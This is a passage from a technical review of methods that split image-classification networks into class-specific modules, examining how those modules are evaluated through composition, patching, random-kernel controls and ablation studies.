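| MobileNet, CIFAR-100 | 62.10% | 31.51% | 62.58% | 13.4% | 7.7% | 0.40 |
| MobileNet, ImageNet-100R | 85.31% | 23.51% | 85.13% | 84.3% | 79.8% | 0.90 |

Over all 15 combinations tested, accuracy averaged 83.9% with ordinary training, 83.7% with MODA and 63.0% with MwT. MODA added 33% to the training time and MwT added 79%. But on ResNet18 with CIFAR-10, MODA lost 2.43 points of accuracy, slightly more than MwT.

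On ResNet18 with ImageNet-100R, MODA barely separated the classes. Each module kept 98% of the network, so matching the ordinary accuracy is unsurprising. On a second subset, of 100 dog breeds, the modules kept 99% of the weights. VGG16's modules look much smaller, at 8.8% of the network, but most of that network's weights are in its fully connected layers. Ngo and colleagues' figures imply that its convolutional layers hold only about 11% of the weights, so a module of this size could still contain four-fifths of them. The implied Jaccard index of 0.78 also suggests that the modules share most of their contents.

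The difference between MODA and MwT also depends on the measure. On VGG16 with CIFAR-10, two MODA modules share 1.4% of the network's weights and two MwT modules share 50.5%, a 36-fold difference. The Jaccard index is 0.35 for MODA and about 0.94 for MwT, and much of that difference comes from the fully connected layers that MwT leaves shared.

On the easier tasks, the separation happened in the later layers. For VGG16 on CIFAR-10, pairs of modules shared more than 99% of the weights in each of the first three convolutional layers and less than 0.15% in each of the last three. MODA applies its losses to every layer, so this pattern supports the usual view that early layers are general-purpose. Without further training, modules combined into classifiers for two to ten classes averaged 94.5% accuracy, compared with 95.2% for the ordinary network and 47.9% for MwT's modules.

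### Larger networks and modules without labels

The group behind MwT has since concluded that the method is "far from practical application", because it handles only convolutional networks and works poorly on large ones. *NeMo* (Bi, Qi and colleagues, 2025) masks individual neurons instead of kernels so that the method would also work on transformers, which now dominate many image and language tasks. A transformer for images cuts each image into patches and lets each patch draw information from the others through units called attention heads. Whole heads would be too coarse as building blocks for modules. The vision transformer that Bi and colleagues describe has 96 heads in 12 layers, so ten modules with no heads in common would get about ten each, and every module would have at least two layers without heads.

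NeMo also replaces MwT's sum of separate losses with a contrastive loss, which pulls the representations of similar examples together and pushes those of dissimilar examples apart. The new loss combines accuracy, cohesion and coupling in one expression and has one setting to tune, where MwT has three. On two vision transformers and four convolutional networks, NeMo's modules were on average 1.72% more accurate than MwT's and 58.10% smaller. At that rate, a module that kept 20% of a network would shrink to about 8%. Bi and colleagues published the work in a software engineering journal in May 2026. The tests again use two image classification data sets, so they extend the method to larger networks more than to harder problems. *CORTEX* (2026), a paper on making language models share and specialise, cites both MwT and MODA.

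Rossigneux and Haroun, in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, leave the class labels out of the separation altogether. Their Sparse Competitive Modules are the blocks of units from the earlier sections, of which each image uses only the one that responds most strongly. The blocks are in the fully connected layers near the output, so the method does not sort convolution kernels. An extra loss, with a weight of 0.1, turns the strength $E_k$ of each block's activations into a probability $q_k$ and rewards two things at once:

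$$q_k(x)=\frac{e^{E_k(x)/\tau}}{\sum_{k'}e^{E_{k'}(x)/\tau}},\qquad L_{\text{route}}=\overline{H(q(x))}-H(\overline{q(x)}).$$

The bars denote averages over the images in a batch, $\tau$ sets how sharply the probabilities favour the strongest block, and $H$ is entropy, which is low when one block has nearly all the probability. With two blocks and two images, the loss is 0.33 − 0.69 = −0.37 if one image has probabilities (0.9, 0.1) and the other has (0.1, 0.9). It is zero if both have (0.9, 0.1) or both have (0.5, 0.5). The loss is therefore lowest when each image strongly favours one block and the batch as a whole uses every block. Without the second term, all the images could end up in one block.

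A small network with four blocks in one layer reached 57.84% accuracy on ImageNet-100, compared with 58.77% for ordinary training. The mutual information between an image's class and its block rose from 0.036 to 0.649, where the maximum is 1.39. Each block handles a group of classes, and classes from the same broad category, such as dogs, shared a block about three times as often as expected by chance.

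Rossigneux and Haroun also trained a version with the same extra loss but with every block active. Its blocks developed class preferences too, but accuracy fell sharply when they kept only the strongest block at test time, because the blocks had learned to rely on one another. This is direct evidence that parts of a network can respond to different classes without being able to classify accurately on their own.

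### The ordinary network as the control

MwT, MODA and the gate all start from the same architectures as ordinary classifiers and reach similar accuracy on small problems. But their extra losses change the weights throughout training, so the separated network is a different solution to the same problem. It shows that the architecture can keep classes separate, with some trade-offs, but not that an ordinary classifier contains the same modules hidden among redundant kernels. Training without the extra losses need not produce such a solution, and it did not in the ordinary VGG16 that Qi and colleagues followed.

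The accuracy lost doesn't cleanly measure how entangled classes naturally are, either. MODA lost far less accuracy than MwT on CIFAR-100, so much of MwT's loss there comes from the method and not from any need for the classes to share kernels. MODA kept its accuracy on ImageNet-100R with ResNet18, but its modules were nearly complete copies of the network.

A fairer control would divide an ordinary network into modules by the same rule used on the separated one. Ngo and colleagues note that their rule works on any network, but their published comparisons apply it only to networks trained with at least two of their losses. A 90% activity cut-off would probably keep most of the ordinary VGG16's kernels for every class.

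Rossigneux and Haroun ran a removal test on both a specially trained network and an ordinary one. They assigned each class to the block that responded to it most strongly, then switched off one block at a time. When they switched off a block in the last fully connected layer before the output layer, its own classes lost 18.15 points more than the others in the specially trained network and 6.77 points more in the ordinary one. One layer earlier, the gaps were almost the same, at 10.99 and 10.58 points, although the special training had made the choice of block about 18 times more informative about the class.

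## Tests of whether the retained kernels are enough

The usual evidence for class modules is that, when recombined, they classify nearly as well as the original network. This tests sufficiency, but the result often depends on more than the retained kernels, because several methods add new layers or further training. To judge the kernels, we need to know how much of the accuracy comes from those additions and how accurate the classifier would be with any similar set of kernels.

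### A module that accepts every image

A cat module that keeps the network's original output layer can label every picture a cat. That layer learned its weights with every kernel present, so without the kernels that respond to trucks, the "truck" score can stay low even for a picture of a truck. Qi and colleagues therefore conclude that a masked network cannot work as a module by itself.

The CIFAR-10 test set has 1,000 images in each of ten classes. A cat module that accepted all 10,000 images would have 100% recall (the share of cats it accepts) but 10% precision (the share of accepted images that are cats).

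Accuracy on the yes-or-no question is misleading too, since a module that rejected everything would be right 90% of the time. Qi and colleagues therefore grade modules by the F1-score, which combines precision $P$ and recall $R$:

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

The module that accepts everything has an F1-score of 18.2%, and one that rejects everything scores zero. A module that accepts 900 of the 1,000 cats and 450 of the 9,000 other images classifies 94.5% of the images correctly, but a third of those it accepts aren't cats. Its F1-score is 76.6%.

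GradSplitter's remedy is the head described earlier, which turns the masked network's ten class scores into one yes-or-no answer. Suppose a cat image scores 8 for "cat" and 1 for "truck", and a truck image scores 8 for "cat" and 5 for "truck". "Cat" is the highest score for both images, but a head that subtracts twice the "truck" score from the "cat" score gets 6 for the cat image and −2 for the truck image, so it can tell them apart by accepting only positive results. This works because the module still responds differently to cats and trucks. If the selection had removed that difference entirely, both images would produce the same ten scores and no head could separate them.

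### What a composed model's accuracy measures

A composed model compares its modules' scores and picks the highest, so it can classify images correctly even if every module assigns every image to its own class. Suppose the cat module gives cats a "cat" score of 9 and trucks 7, while the truck module gives trucks a "truck" score of 8 and cats 6. Each module may rank its own class first for both kinds of image, yet the composed model labels both correctly. CNNSplitter, which has no heads, relies on such comparisons, so its average accuracy of 89.77% does not measure how well any of its modules would work alone.

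The comparison can also fail when the modules are good. Adding 4 points to all of the truck module's scores would make the composed model label cats as trucks, although the truck module would still separate the two classes as well as before. Composed accuracy therefore depends partly on whether the modules' scores are on the same scale.

A module does not get a higher composed accuracy for being small. When Qi and colleagues varied GradSplitter's size penalty, the modules that kept every kernel had the highest composed accuracy.

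The F1-scores of individual modules are more informative. Qi and colleagues report them for ten SimCNN networks, each trained on a different uneven sample of CIFAR-10. They measured the scores on 2,000 test images set aside for choosing modules. Car modules scored between 78% and 92%, cat modules between 59% and 67%, and dog modules between 35% and 77%. All these scores are well above the 18% that a module would get by accepting every image, but many of the modules would be poor detectors.

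A composed model can come close to the original network's overall accuracy even when one of its ten modules is poor. The worst dog module, at 35.09%, came from a network whose composed model was 76.61% accurate, only 0.58 points below the original. The original network may also have been bad at dogs, since its training sample was uneven. The published comparison gives only its overall accuracy, so we can't tell whether the search caused the dog module's weakness.

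### What the added training contributes

Each GradSplitter head has two small layers with 121 trained parameters, including biases. Ten heads have 1,210, compared with 42,240 values in the masks of a ten-class SimCNN. The heads learn quickly. After the first epoch, when the modules still had all their kernels, the composed model was already close to the original network's accuracy.

At that point, the heads had only converted a complete network into ten yes-or-no classifiers. In the later passes, the conversion still worked with more than half the kernels removed, but these results don't separate the effect of choosing the right kernels from that of adjusting the heads to whatever kernels remain. Training all ten heads on the composed model's error can also put the modules' scores on a common scale.

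In MwT, which separates classes during training, Qi and colleagues build a classifier for, say, cats and trucks by merging the two modules and attaching a new output layer that turns the ten old scores into two. The new layer starts with random weights. They then train the merged model for about five passes on the original training images of those classes.

They compared these sub-models with ordinary networks on randomly chosen sets of classes from CIFAR-10 and SVHN, using up to ten sets of each size. The figures are averages over VGG16 and ResNet18 on both data sets.

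| Classes to tell apart | Kernels kept | Ordinary network | Merged MwT modules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 34.03% | 99.25% | 99.25% |
| 3 | 50.18% | 98.46% | 98.01% |
| 5 | 63.78% | 96.34% | 95.68% |
| 7 | 73.00% | 94.80% | 93.75% |
| 9 | 80.52% | 94.50% | 93.39% |

With two classes, the sub-models perform as well as the full network on average, with about a third of its kernels and a fifth of its arithmetic. They do slightly better on SVHN with VGG16 and slightly worse on CIFAR-10. With more classes, the sub-models lose more performance, although they keep more kernels. Qi and colleagues suggest that harder tasks need more of the network.

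The reported accuracies for all ten classes match those of the whole MwT networks to the last digit, even though the merged modules had lost an average of 17% of the kernels. The ten-class figures therefore probably come from the whole networks, not from merged modules.

*DNN Modularization via Activation-Driven Training* reports that MwT's merged modules averaged only 47.9% accuracy without further training, so that training matters a great deal. The modules may still have held useful features that their later layers could no longer use once the mask generators were removed. A few passes of training could restore the connection between the features and those layers, or teach the network the two-class task afresh. Accuracy after training doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

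MODA's composed models need no further training, and they performed nearly as well as the ordinary networks on a sample of 14,697 sub-tasks. Because further training can't explain this result, it is better evidence that the retained parts are enough by themselves, at least on the easier data sets, where MODA's modules are much smaller than the network.

### Using modules to patch weak networks

In their patching experiment, Qi and colleagues replaced a weak network's score for one class with the score of a module from a stronger network. They built 90 weak networks, some with too few layers, some trained only halfway, and some overfitted, meaning they fitted their training images closely but did badly on new ones.

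The CIFAR versions each recognised nine classes from CIFAR-100, such as apple, camel and clock, plus one target class from CIFAR-10. The module for the target class came from a network trained only on CIFAR-10, which has no apple or camel class. The SVHN versions recognised the digits 6 to 9 plus one target digit from 0 to 4.

Scores from two networks may be on different scales, so the program first rescales the module's outputs. It collects those outputs on training images of the module's own class and maps the lowest to 0 and the highest to 1. If they ran from 0.2 to 1.0, a new image with an output of 0.6 would get 0.5. The program then converts the weak network's scores to probabilities and replaces the target class's probability with the module's rescaled output.

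Patching with GradSplitter modules raised precision on the target class by an average of 17.13 percentage points, recall by 4.95 and F1 by 11.47. The gains vary greatly with the type of network. Each row below averages the results for SimCNN and ResCNN on both data sets.

| Kind of weak network | Change in precision | Change in recall | Change in F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too few layers | +11.1 | −1.9 | +3.9 |
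| Training stopped early | +25.4 | +17.5 | +24.5 |
| Overfitted | +14.9 | −0.7 | +6.0 |

F1 rose in all 12 combinations of network, data and weakness, but most of the gain comes from networks that had not finished training. Recall fell in seven of the 12, so those patched networks missed more images of the target class than before. Qi and colleagues attribute this to the usual trade-off between precision and recall.

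Accuracy on the other classes also improved, by 1.85 points on average, and rose in 83 of the 90 patched networks. Some images that the weak network had misclassified as the target class were now classified correctly. The modules must therefore have scored many images of unfamiliar classes low enough for the weak network's own prediction to be used.

The experiment supports the practical claim that a module from a strong network can improve a weak one. To show that the module works as well as the full network it came from, the researchers would also have to patch the weak network with the full network's score for the same class. The published results compare the patched networks with the unpatched ones and with those patched with CNNSplitter's modules, which raised F1 by about four points less than GradSplitter's.

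### Building classifiers from several networks

Qi and colleagues also built models by picking the module with the highest F1-score for each class from a pool. The pools came from the 60 networks they had split with GradSplitter. With SimCNN on CIFAR-10, the composed model reached 86.26%, while the best single network in the pool reached 81.01%. Across 14 such pools, some of which mixed network designs, the average gain was 5.18 points.

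The composed model had an advantage because its modules came from several networks that learned from different images. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that the gain may vanish if the networks train on similar data. A fair comparison would choose the best parent network for each class in the same way but use the whole network, to separate the benefit of pooling networks from the quality of the modules. As a reference point, a SimCNN trained on all the CIFAR-10 training images except those held back for validation reached 89.77%.

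A harder test combines modules that were never trained to reject each other's classes. Qi and colleagues paired each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes with each of the ten SVHN digits for three network designs, giving 300 two-class problems, such as telling a cat from a photographed 8. Networks trained from scratch for 30 epochs averaged about 99.8% accuracy, and the composed models scored 2.46 points lower.

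The composed models got about 2.7% of the images wrong, roughly 12 times as many as the networks trained from scratch, which got about 0.2% wrong. The loss in accuracy looks small because the task is easy. The SimCNN results for cats are much worse than the average. Over the ten digits, the composed models averaged about 90% accuracy, against 99.3% for networks trained from scratch. For cats and 8s, the composed model reached 84.18%, against 99.07% for the network trained from scratch.

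People can easily tell a cat from a house number, but the cat module had learned only to tell cats from the nine other CIFAR-10 classes, and the digit module only to tell an 8 from other digits. Qi and colleagues suggest that the modules made mistakes because they had never processed images from the other data set. Another possible cause is that the cat module gave many real cats low scores, as its poor F1-scores suggest, so that even an uncertain score from the digit module could exceed them.

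Pan and Rajan found a similar pattern with their modules, which switch off positions in feature maps. They chose four classes from each of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, combined the modules in pairs and compared them with two-class networks trained from scratch. Pairs from the same data set were 2.5 points more accurate than those networks on average. They were 6.6 points more accurate on CIFAR-10 and 1.5 on Tiny ImageNet, but 0.67 points less accurate on CIFAR-100.

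Much of the CIFAR-10 gain may come from weak baselines. On one pair of classes, the new network reached 81.2%, compared with 92.9% for the modules. That network was trained on only those two classes, so it had a fifth of the training images used for the modules' parent. The complete parent, restricted to choosing between the same two classes, would have been a stronger baseline.

Pan and Rajan report that pairing a module from CIFAR-10 with one from CIFAR-100 gave accuracy 12.06 points lower than that of networks trained from scratch, though the gaps in their individual results average 12.7. They then repeated the step that exposes a module to examples of other classes, this time using images of the class it would be paired with. This reduced the gap to 7.63 points. The modules were still wrong about 10% of the time, compared with about 2.6% for the networks trained from scratch.

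These results mean that a module for cats may contain enough kernels to separate cats from the other classes in its original data set but still lack what it needs to reject other images. Reusing it for a new task can therefore require examples from that task, even if nobody retrains a complete network.

Pan and Rajan also replaced modules in a composed model with modules of the same class from a better network, which raised accuracy by an average of 0.7 points. In a reconstruction of the Google Photos case, they added a person class and a gorilla class to Tiny ImageNet and trained a network on the resulting 202 classes. The network's top-1 accuracy was 26.6%, and its composed modules reached 26.0%. Replacing the gorilla module with one from a better-trained network raised the composed modules' accuracy to 27.2%.

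Pan and Rajan conclude that replacing and reusing modules can solve the problem. But they report overall accuracy, and the fault was a confusion between two classes. If the classes were equally common, gorillas would make up about 0.5% of the images, so a successful repair would barely change overall accuracy. Dropping the gorilla module lowered the composed model's accuracy by 2 points, more than losing one such class could account for, and they don't explain why.

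### The missing control: an equal number of random kernels

If a cat module keeps 1,700 kernels and recognises cats, the selection may not be the reason. Perhaps any 1,700 kernels from the same trained network would do as well once they had a trained head. Checking this requires random subsets of the same size, with the same head, added training and test images.

The published evaluations of CNNSplitter, GradSplitter and MwT do not include this control, nor do Pan and Rajan's experiments. They compare modules with complete networks, networks trained from scratch or modules made by another method. CNNSplitter's "random groups" experiment is different because only the grouping of kernels was random, and the usual search then looked for the best combination.

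That experiment gives a hint of how random subsets perform without heads. On SimCNN with CIFAR-10, the search with random groups reached only 36.50%. The search began with randomly thinned modules and kept the best of many thousands, so an unselected random subset would presumably do no better. On ResCNN, the same search reached 84.20%, so it is less clear how much careful selection matters there. These results can't be used to predict how random subsets would perform after further training.

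*Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization* (Béna and Goodman, 2021) shows why trained additions need a control. The researchers studied small recurrent networks, each made of two groups of 100 units. Each group received one handwritten digit, and the whole network had to return one digit or the other depending on whether both were odd or even. To test whether each group had specialised in its own digit, the researchers froze the network and retrained only the output layer.

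The retrained layer performed very well even when the groups had random, untrained weights. The task was simple, and the 100 units carried so much information about the image that the new layer could learn to identify the digit from them. High accuracy was therefore not evidence of what the groups had learned. Béna and Goodman put a bottleneck of five units before the final layer. The bottleneck could carry the digit's identity but little else about the image.

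GradSplitter's heads already have a bottleneck of this kind because they receive only ten class scores, not the feature maps, so a head is less likely to do the recognising by itself. MwT's new output layer also receives only ten scores, but the passes that follow train the sub-model too, so its kernels can change to suit the new task. The random control is therefore most important for MwT's 99.25% result.

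Searching for a mask can itself be a form of training. Béna and Goodman point to earlier work on supermasks, which are masks that make a network with random weights classify well. Training the mask only selects which weights to keep and never changes their values. A mask trained to find the part of a network that recognises cats might therefore assemble a cat recogniser that the original network never used.

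Béna and Goodman also used such masks. They gave every weight a score, kept the top 5% and adjusted the scores until the remaining weights could recognise a chosen digit. To check that the method measured something the network had learned, they also applied it to untrained networks. The masks from trained networks performed "substantially better", so the masks alone did not account for their performance.

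The same check would suit GradSplitter, which also trains masks while the weights stay fixed. It would run GradSplitter on a SimCNN with random weights and compare the result with the 88.90% GradSplitter reached on the trained network. The gap would probably be large, because GradSplitter has less freedom than a supermask to build a classifier out of random parts. A supermask chooses among individual weights, whereas GradSplitter has one switch per kernel (4,224 per module), and each switch turns a whole feature map on or off. But this is only an expectation, and the recurrent networks in Béna and Goodman's study were much smaller and processed easier images.

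If masks do much better on a trained network than on an untrained one, the modules depend on what the network learned. They may still not depend on which kernels the search kept, because almost any combination of a trained network's kernels could be useful for recognizing cats. Of the two controls, only the random subsets test this. Each subset should keep the same number of kernels in each layer as the module, since a module with most of its early kernels and few late ones would otherwise be compared with a subset whose kernels are distributed differently across the layers.

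To test whether the selection is specific to a class, a researcher could also take the kernels chosen for trucks, attach a new head and train that head to recognise cats. If the truck kernels did as well as the cat kernels, the cat module's accuracy would not be evidence that its kernels are specific to cats. This result would not be surprising for CNNSplitter, because its modules probably overlap about as much as random kernel sets of the same size.

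A first version of the random control would take about 23 minutes with SimCNN on a sample of CIFAR-10, using five training passes for each of ten random draws. One pass of GradSplitter's training took 28 seconds in that setting, and the heads did most of their learning in the first pass.

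## Tests that remove the kernels

Composed models keep a class's kernels and discard the rest. To test whether the full network also needs those kernels, researchers switch them off in that network and measure its accuracy on each class.

### The pattern to look for

The result to look for is the double dissociation described earlier, in which removing the cat kernels lowers accuracy only on cats and removing the truck kernels lowers it only on trucks. Without the truck test, cats might just be a fragile class whose accuracy drops whichever kernels are removed.

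Classes differ in how much accuracy they lose when random kernels are removed. In *Under the Hood of Neural Networks*, Meyes, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues (2020) trained three small networks on handwritten digits, Japanese characters and clothes. Each network had three convolutional layers of 64 kernels. They removed a random half of the kernels from one layer at a time and measured the accuracy lost on each class. When they did this to the first layer of the character network, one class lost 30.9 percentage points and another lost 0.4. A test of cat kernels therefore needs a baseline, the accuracy lost on cats when the same number of random kernels is removed from the same layers.

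Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, give one example of the complete pattern and one with half of it missing. Their networks did arithmetic on two-digit numbers, keeping only the last two digits of each answer. A recurrent network added two separate pairs of numbers, and a feedforward network either added or multiplied a single pair. After training, the researchers froze the weights, identified the ones each task needed, and deleted them.

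| Network | Weights removed | Accuracy on first task | Accuracy on second task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two additions | First addition's | 2% | 100% |
| Two additions | Second addition's | 99% | 2% |
| Addition and multiplication | Addition's | 13% | 69% |
| Addition and multiplication | Multiplication's | 20% | 17% |

Removing either set of weights destroys one addition task and leaves the other intact, so the two additions use separate weights. In the other network, removing the addition weights hurts addition much more than multiplication, which suggests partial separation, but removing the multiplication weights ruins both tasks. Multiplication used 3.8 times as many weights as addition, so removing them probably took out much of what addition needed.

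### One kernel at a time

In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou and colleagues removed kernels one at a time from AlexNet and ResNet18 networks trained on ImageNet or on Places, a collection of 1.6 million photographs in 365 scene classes. They removed each kernel by setting its weights and bias to zero, then measured accuracy on held-out images.

Removing the kernel that responded to beds lowered AlexNet's overall accuracy on Places from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 points and on bedrooms by 15. Those two losses lower the average over 365 classes by only about 0.1 points. Removing a kernel that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. For more than half of the kernels in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, removing the kernel lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points, while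 no single removal changed overall accuracy by as much as one point.

Some of these losses will be due to chance, because Zhou and colleagues report the worst of 365 losses, each measured on 200 images. As a control, they mixed the layer's feature maps with a random rotation, deleted one of the mixed channels, and reversed the rotation. This did less damage to the worst-hit class than deleting a real kernel, so the real kernels were more specialised than arbitrary combinations of them.

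They then removed kernels in groups. For each class, they repeatedly took out the remaining kernel in the last convolutional layer whose removal lowered that class's accuracy most. On average, removing five kernels lowered a class's accuracy by about 28 points, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40. In the classes they plotted, accuracy was very low after 10 to 15 removals. Removing random kernels made almost no difference.

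AlexNet's last convolutional layer has 256 kernels, so removing about 5% of them was enough to ruin accuracy on a class. This is good evidence that small sets of kernels can be necessary for a class in an ordinary network, but not that they are specific to it, because Zhou and colleagues report only how these group removals affected the chosen class. Removing the kernels needed for bedrooms may also ruin accuracy on youth hostels. They also describe a single validation set, and if they used the same images to choose the kernels and to measure the damage, the reported losses are somewhat exaggerated.

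Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, found that removing different units from the same layer had very different effects. Their fully connected network had hidden layers of 20 and 10 units and recognised 94.6% of handwritten digits. Removing one unit lowered overall accuracy by 44.5 points and accuracy on each of the digits 1, 4, 7 and 9 by more than 80 points. Removing another mainly lowered accuracy on the digit 1, and removing a third lowered overall accuracy by only 1.4 points. Some removals improved accuracy on a class, such as one that raised accuracy on the digit 5 by 5.7 points but lowered overall accuracy by 25.4 points.

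### Whether selective kernels matter more

Choosing kernels by their response to a class would be easier to justify if the most selective kernels were also the most important. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos and colleagues found, as mentioned earlier, that selectivity is a poor guide to importance. If a unit's average activation is $\mu_{\max}$ for the class that activates it most and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ for all the other classes, its selectivity is

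$$\frac{\mu_{\max}-\mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max}+\mu_{\text{rest}}}.$$

A kernel that averages 6 for cats and 2 for everything else scores 0.5. One that responds equally to every class scores 0, and one that responds only to cats scores 1.

Morcos and colleagues removed units one at a time and recorded how much the network's overall test loss changed. In convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, the rank correlation between a kernel's selectivity and the damage from removing it was −0.428, so removing more selective kernels tended to do less harm. In a small fully connected network for handwritten digits, the correlation was 0.095, close to zero. They concluded that highly selective units may not be necessary for good performance, and that studying them may give a misleading picture of the network.

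Zhou and colleagues found the same thing when they measured overall accuracy. When they measured the largest loss in any one class, the result reversed, and more selective kernels did more damage. Both results can be true. Suppose removing one kernel lowers accuracy on a single scene class by 40 points, and removing another lowers it on every class by half a point. Overall accuracy falls by 0.11 points in the first case and 0.5 in the second, so the second kernel seems almost five times as important, although only the first causes a large loss in any one class.

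The choice of measure settles most of the dispute, but selectivity still doesn't reliably identify the class that depends most on a kernel. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict, from a kernel's selectivity for each class, which class would be harmed most by its removal. On kernels from two networks that it had not been trained on, the classifier was right 38% of the time, compared with about 0.3% for guessing among the 365 classes. Using selectivity to assign each kernel to one class would therefore still put most kernels in the wrong class, though some of the mistakes may be between similar scenes, such as bedrooms and youth hostels.

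Leavitt and Morcos (2020) changed the question in *Selectivity considered harmful*. Removing a selective kernel from a finished network shows whether that network relies on it. It can't show whether the network had to learn selective kernels in the first place. They therefore added selectivity to the training loss:

$$L=\text{cross-entropy}-\alpha\,\overline{SI},$$

where $\overline{SI}$ is the average selectivity of the network's kernels. A negative $\alpha$ discourages selectivity and a positive one encourages it. They trained 20 networks with different random seeds for each setting.

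With ResNet20 on CIFAR-10, they cut average selectivity by a factor of 2.5 without affecting test accuracy. Cutting it by a factor of about 20, to nearly zero, lowered accuracy by about two points. With ResNet18 on Tiny ImageNet, reducing selectivity raised accuracy by more than two points. They also checked whether selectivity had merely shifted from single kernels to combinations of kernels, and found that it had fallen in the combinations too. A follow-up by the same researchers, summarised in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, found that networks with less selectivity were more robust to naturally occurring image corruptions.

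Zhou's result therefore holds for networks that have developed selective kernels, but Leavitt and Morcos show that image classification doesn't require such kernels. This matters for modules because a list of "cat kernels" based on response would be close to arbitrary in a network that has almost no selectivity but still recognises cats.

Leavitt and Morcos also found that encouraging selectivity, even slightly, significantly lowered accuracy. This seems to conflict with the results for the class-specific gate, which made kernels more class-specific without lowering accuracy on CIFAR-10, though it did lower accuracy on ImageNet. One difference is that the gate acts only on the last convolutional layer and lets similar classes share kernels. But Leavitt and Morcos found broadly similar results when they restricted their penalty to the final three layers, so the choice of layers probably doesn't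 fully explain the conflict.

### Removing the kernels assigned to a class

Liang and colleagues ran a removal test on the networks they had trained with and without that gate. In the gated ResNet20, they removed every kernel in the last convolutional layer whose entry for "plane" in the gate table was above 0.5. In the ordinary ResNet20, they removed the 10% of kernels with the highest average activation for planes, about six of the 64. The gated network then failed to recognise planes, while the ordinary network still recognised them. Removing the kernels for both planes and dogs gave a similar result.

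They conclude that the gated network needs its class kernels because the remaining ones respond mainly to other classes and can't replace them. The result supports this, but the comparison with the ordinary network isn't fair because they chose the kernels by different rules in the two networks. A high average activation for planes doesn't mean that a kernel responds more to planes than to trucks, or that the output layer gives it much weight. They may also have removed more kernels from the gated network, where each class has about six kernels to itself and shares about four others.

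The AlexNet experiment showed that an ordinary network can also lose its ability to recognize a class when researchers choose kernels by how much damage their removal does. The same might not happen in ResNet20, which differs from AlexNet in design and training data. Repeating the plane test on the ordinary ResNet20 with kernels chosen this way would show whether its recognition of planes depends on a small set of kernels that selecting by average activation missed.

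Liang and colleagues plot the results as confusion matrices, which count how often images of each true class receive each predicted label, and they give no accuracies in the text. They also don't report a test that removes random kernels or one that removes only the kernels of a different class.

### Leaving one class out

Csordás and colleagues tested all ten CIFAR-10 classes, using individual weights instead of kernels. They argue that two functions can share a unit but use different weights, so a unit is too coarse to separate them.

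Their method resembles GradSplitter's, with one switch per weight. Each weight $w_i$ has a trainable number $l_i$, and the program keeps the weight with probability $\sigma(l_i)=1/(1+e^{-l_i})$, which starts at 0.9. With the weights frozen, training minimises

$$L_{\text{task}}(w\odot b)+\alpha\sum_i l_i,$$

where $b$ is a random draw of ones and zeros with those probabilities, and $w\odot b$ is the network with the switched-off weights set to zero. The second term pushes every weight towards removal unless the task needs it. At the end, the program keeps each weight whose probability is above 0.5. To choose $\alpha$, they increase it until accuracy on the full task begins to fall, then reduce it slightly.

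They first trained a control mask on all ten classes, then ten more masks, leaving out a different class each time. If some weights serve only planes, the mask trained without planes should drop them. They always used the control mask for the output layer, because training could otherwise remove the connections to the "plane" output and make the result trivial.

In a small network with four convolutional layers, accuracy on the left-out class fell by 40% to 60% compared with the control. In ResNet-110, a much deeper network with 93% accuracy, the fall was close to 100%. Accuracy on the other nine classes changed little, and Csordás and colleagues suggest that the small drops may be noise from the random draws. The same happened whichever class was left out, so the results fit both halves of the pattern.

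The networks tended to assign images from the left-out class to similar classes. Without the plane weights, the network labelled planes as birds or ships, which also often have a blue background. Removing the weights specific to cats improved accuracy on dogs, and removing those specific to dogs improved accuracy on cats. Trucks and cars were also closely related. The confusions were similar in all the networks tested, so they probably come more from the images than from the design of the network.

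The test is weaker than it looks because each mask keeps only what the other nine classes need. It removes the weights that serve planes alone, but also any spare weights that no class currently needs. A strict removal test would delete the plane weights but leave the spare ones. The experiment shows only that the parts sufficient for nine classes are not sufficient for the tenth.

Second, "plane" is always a wrong answer while the mask for the other nine classes is being trained, so removing a weight that raises the "plane" score can improve the result even if that weight is useful elsewhere. This may partly explain why accuracy on dogs rises when cats are removed from the training images. To check that masking does not create new computations, Csordás and colleagues masked only the early or only the late layers of several networks, including the small image classifier. Accuracy dropped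 only slightly in nearly every case, which suggests that the masked layers still did roughly what they had done before. This check doesn't rule out a bias against the missing class.

The paper does not report how much the ten CIFAR-10 masks overlap. Csordás and colleagues rely on lost accuracy and avoid drawing conclusions from overlap where they can, because nobody knows how much sharing to expect. To test whether the same task gives the same mask twice, they trained two masks for each of ten random pairs of classes in each of ten small networks. The two masks for a pair had an average Jaccard index of 0.933. Two random masks would overlap that much only if each kept about 96.5% of the weights. The trained masks were more repeatable than those in the winning-ticket studies, which suggests that GradSplitter's masks might also be fairly stable across seeds, although weight masks and kernel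 masks may behave differently.

### Backups and unfamiliar inputs

Redundant units can make a single removal look harmless. Meyes and colleagues removed pairs of units from their digit classifier and found that removing some pairs did more damage than the two single removals combined. In one case, the network misclassified more than half of the images of a digit only when both units were missing.

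The networks that performed two additions contained backups on a larger scale. When Csordás and colleagues removed one addition's weights from the hidden layers and reduced the input and output layers to the weights the control mask kept, accuracy on that addition fell as low as 7%. When they removed the same hidden weights but left the input and output layers complete, accuracy was around 90% on both additions. They conclude that the network contains several subnetworks that can each do the task fairly well. The CIFAR-10 test might likewise have shown smaller drops in accuracy if they had left the spare weights in.

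Dropout, a training method that switches off random units so that the network can't depend on any one of them, shows why the size of the removed set matters. In AlexNet, Zhou and colleagues found that dropout in the last convolutional layer greatly reduced the damage from removing any single kernel there. But when Csordás and colleagues removed whole sets of weights from the small CIFAR-10 network, the left-out class lost more accuracy with dropout than without it. Dropout probably spreads each class over several kernels, so removing one does little damage unless the others are removed too. Class modules contain hundreds of kernels, so the tests on whole sets are more relevant to them.

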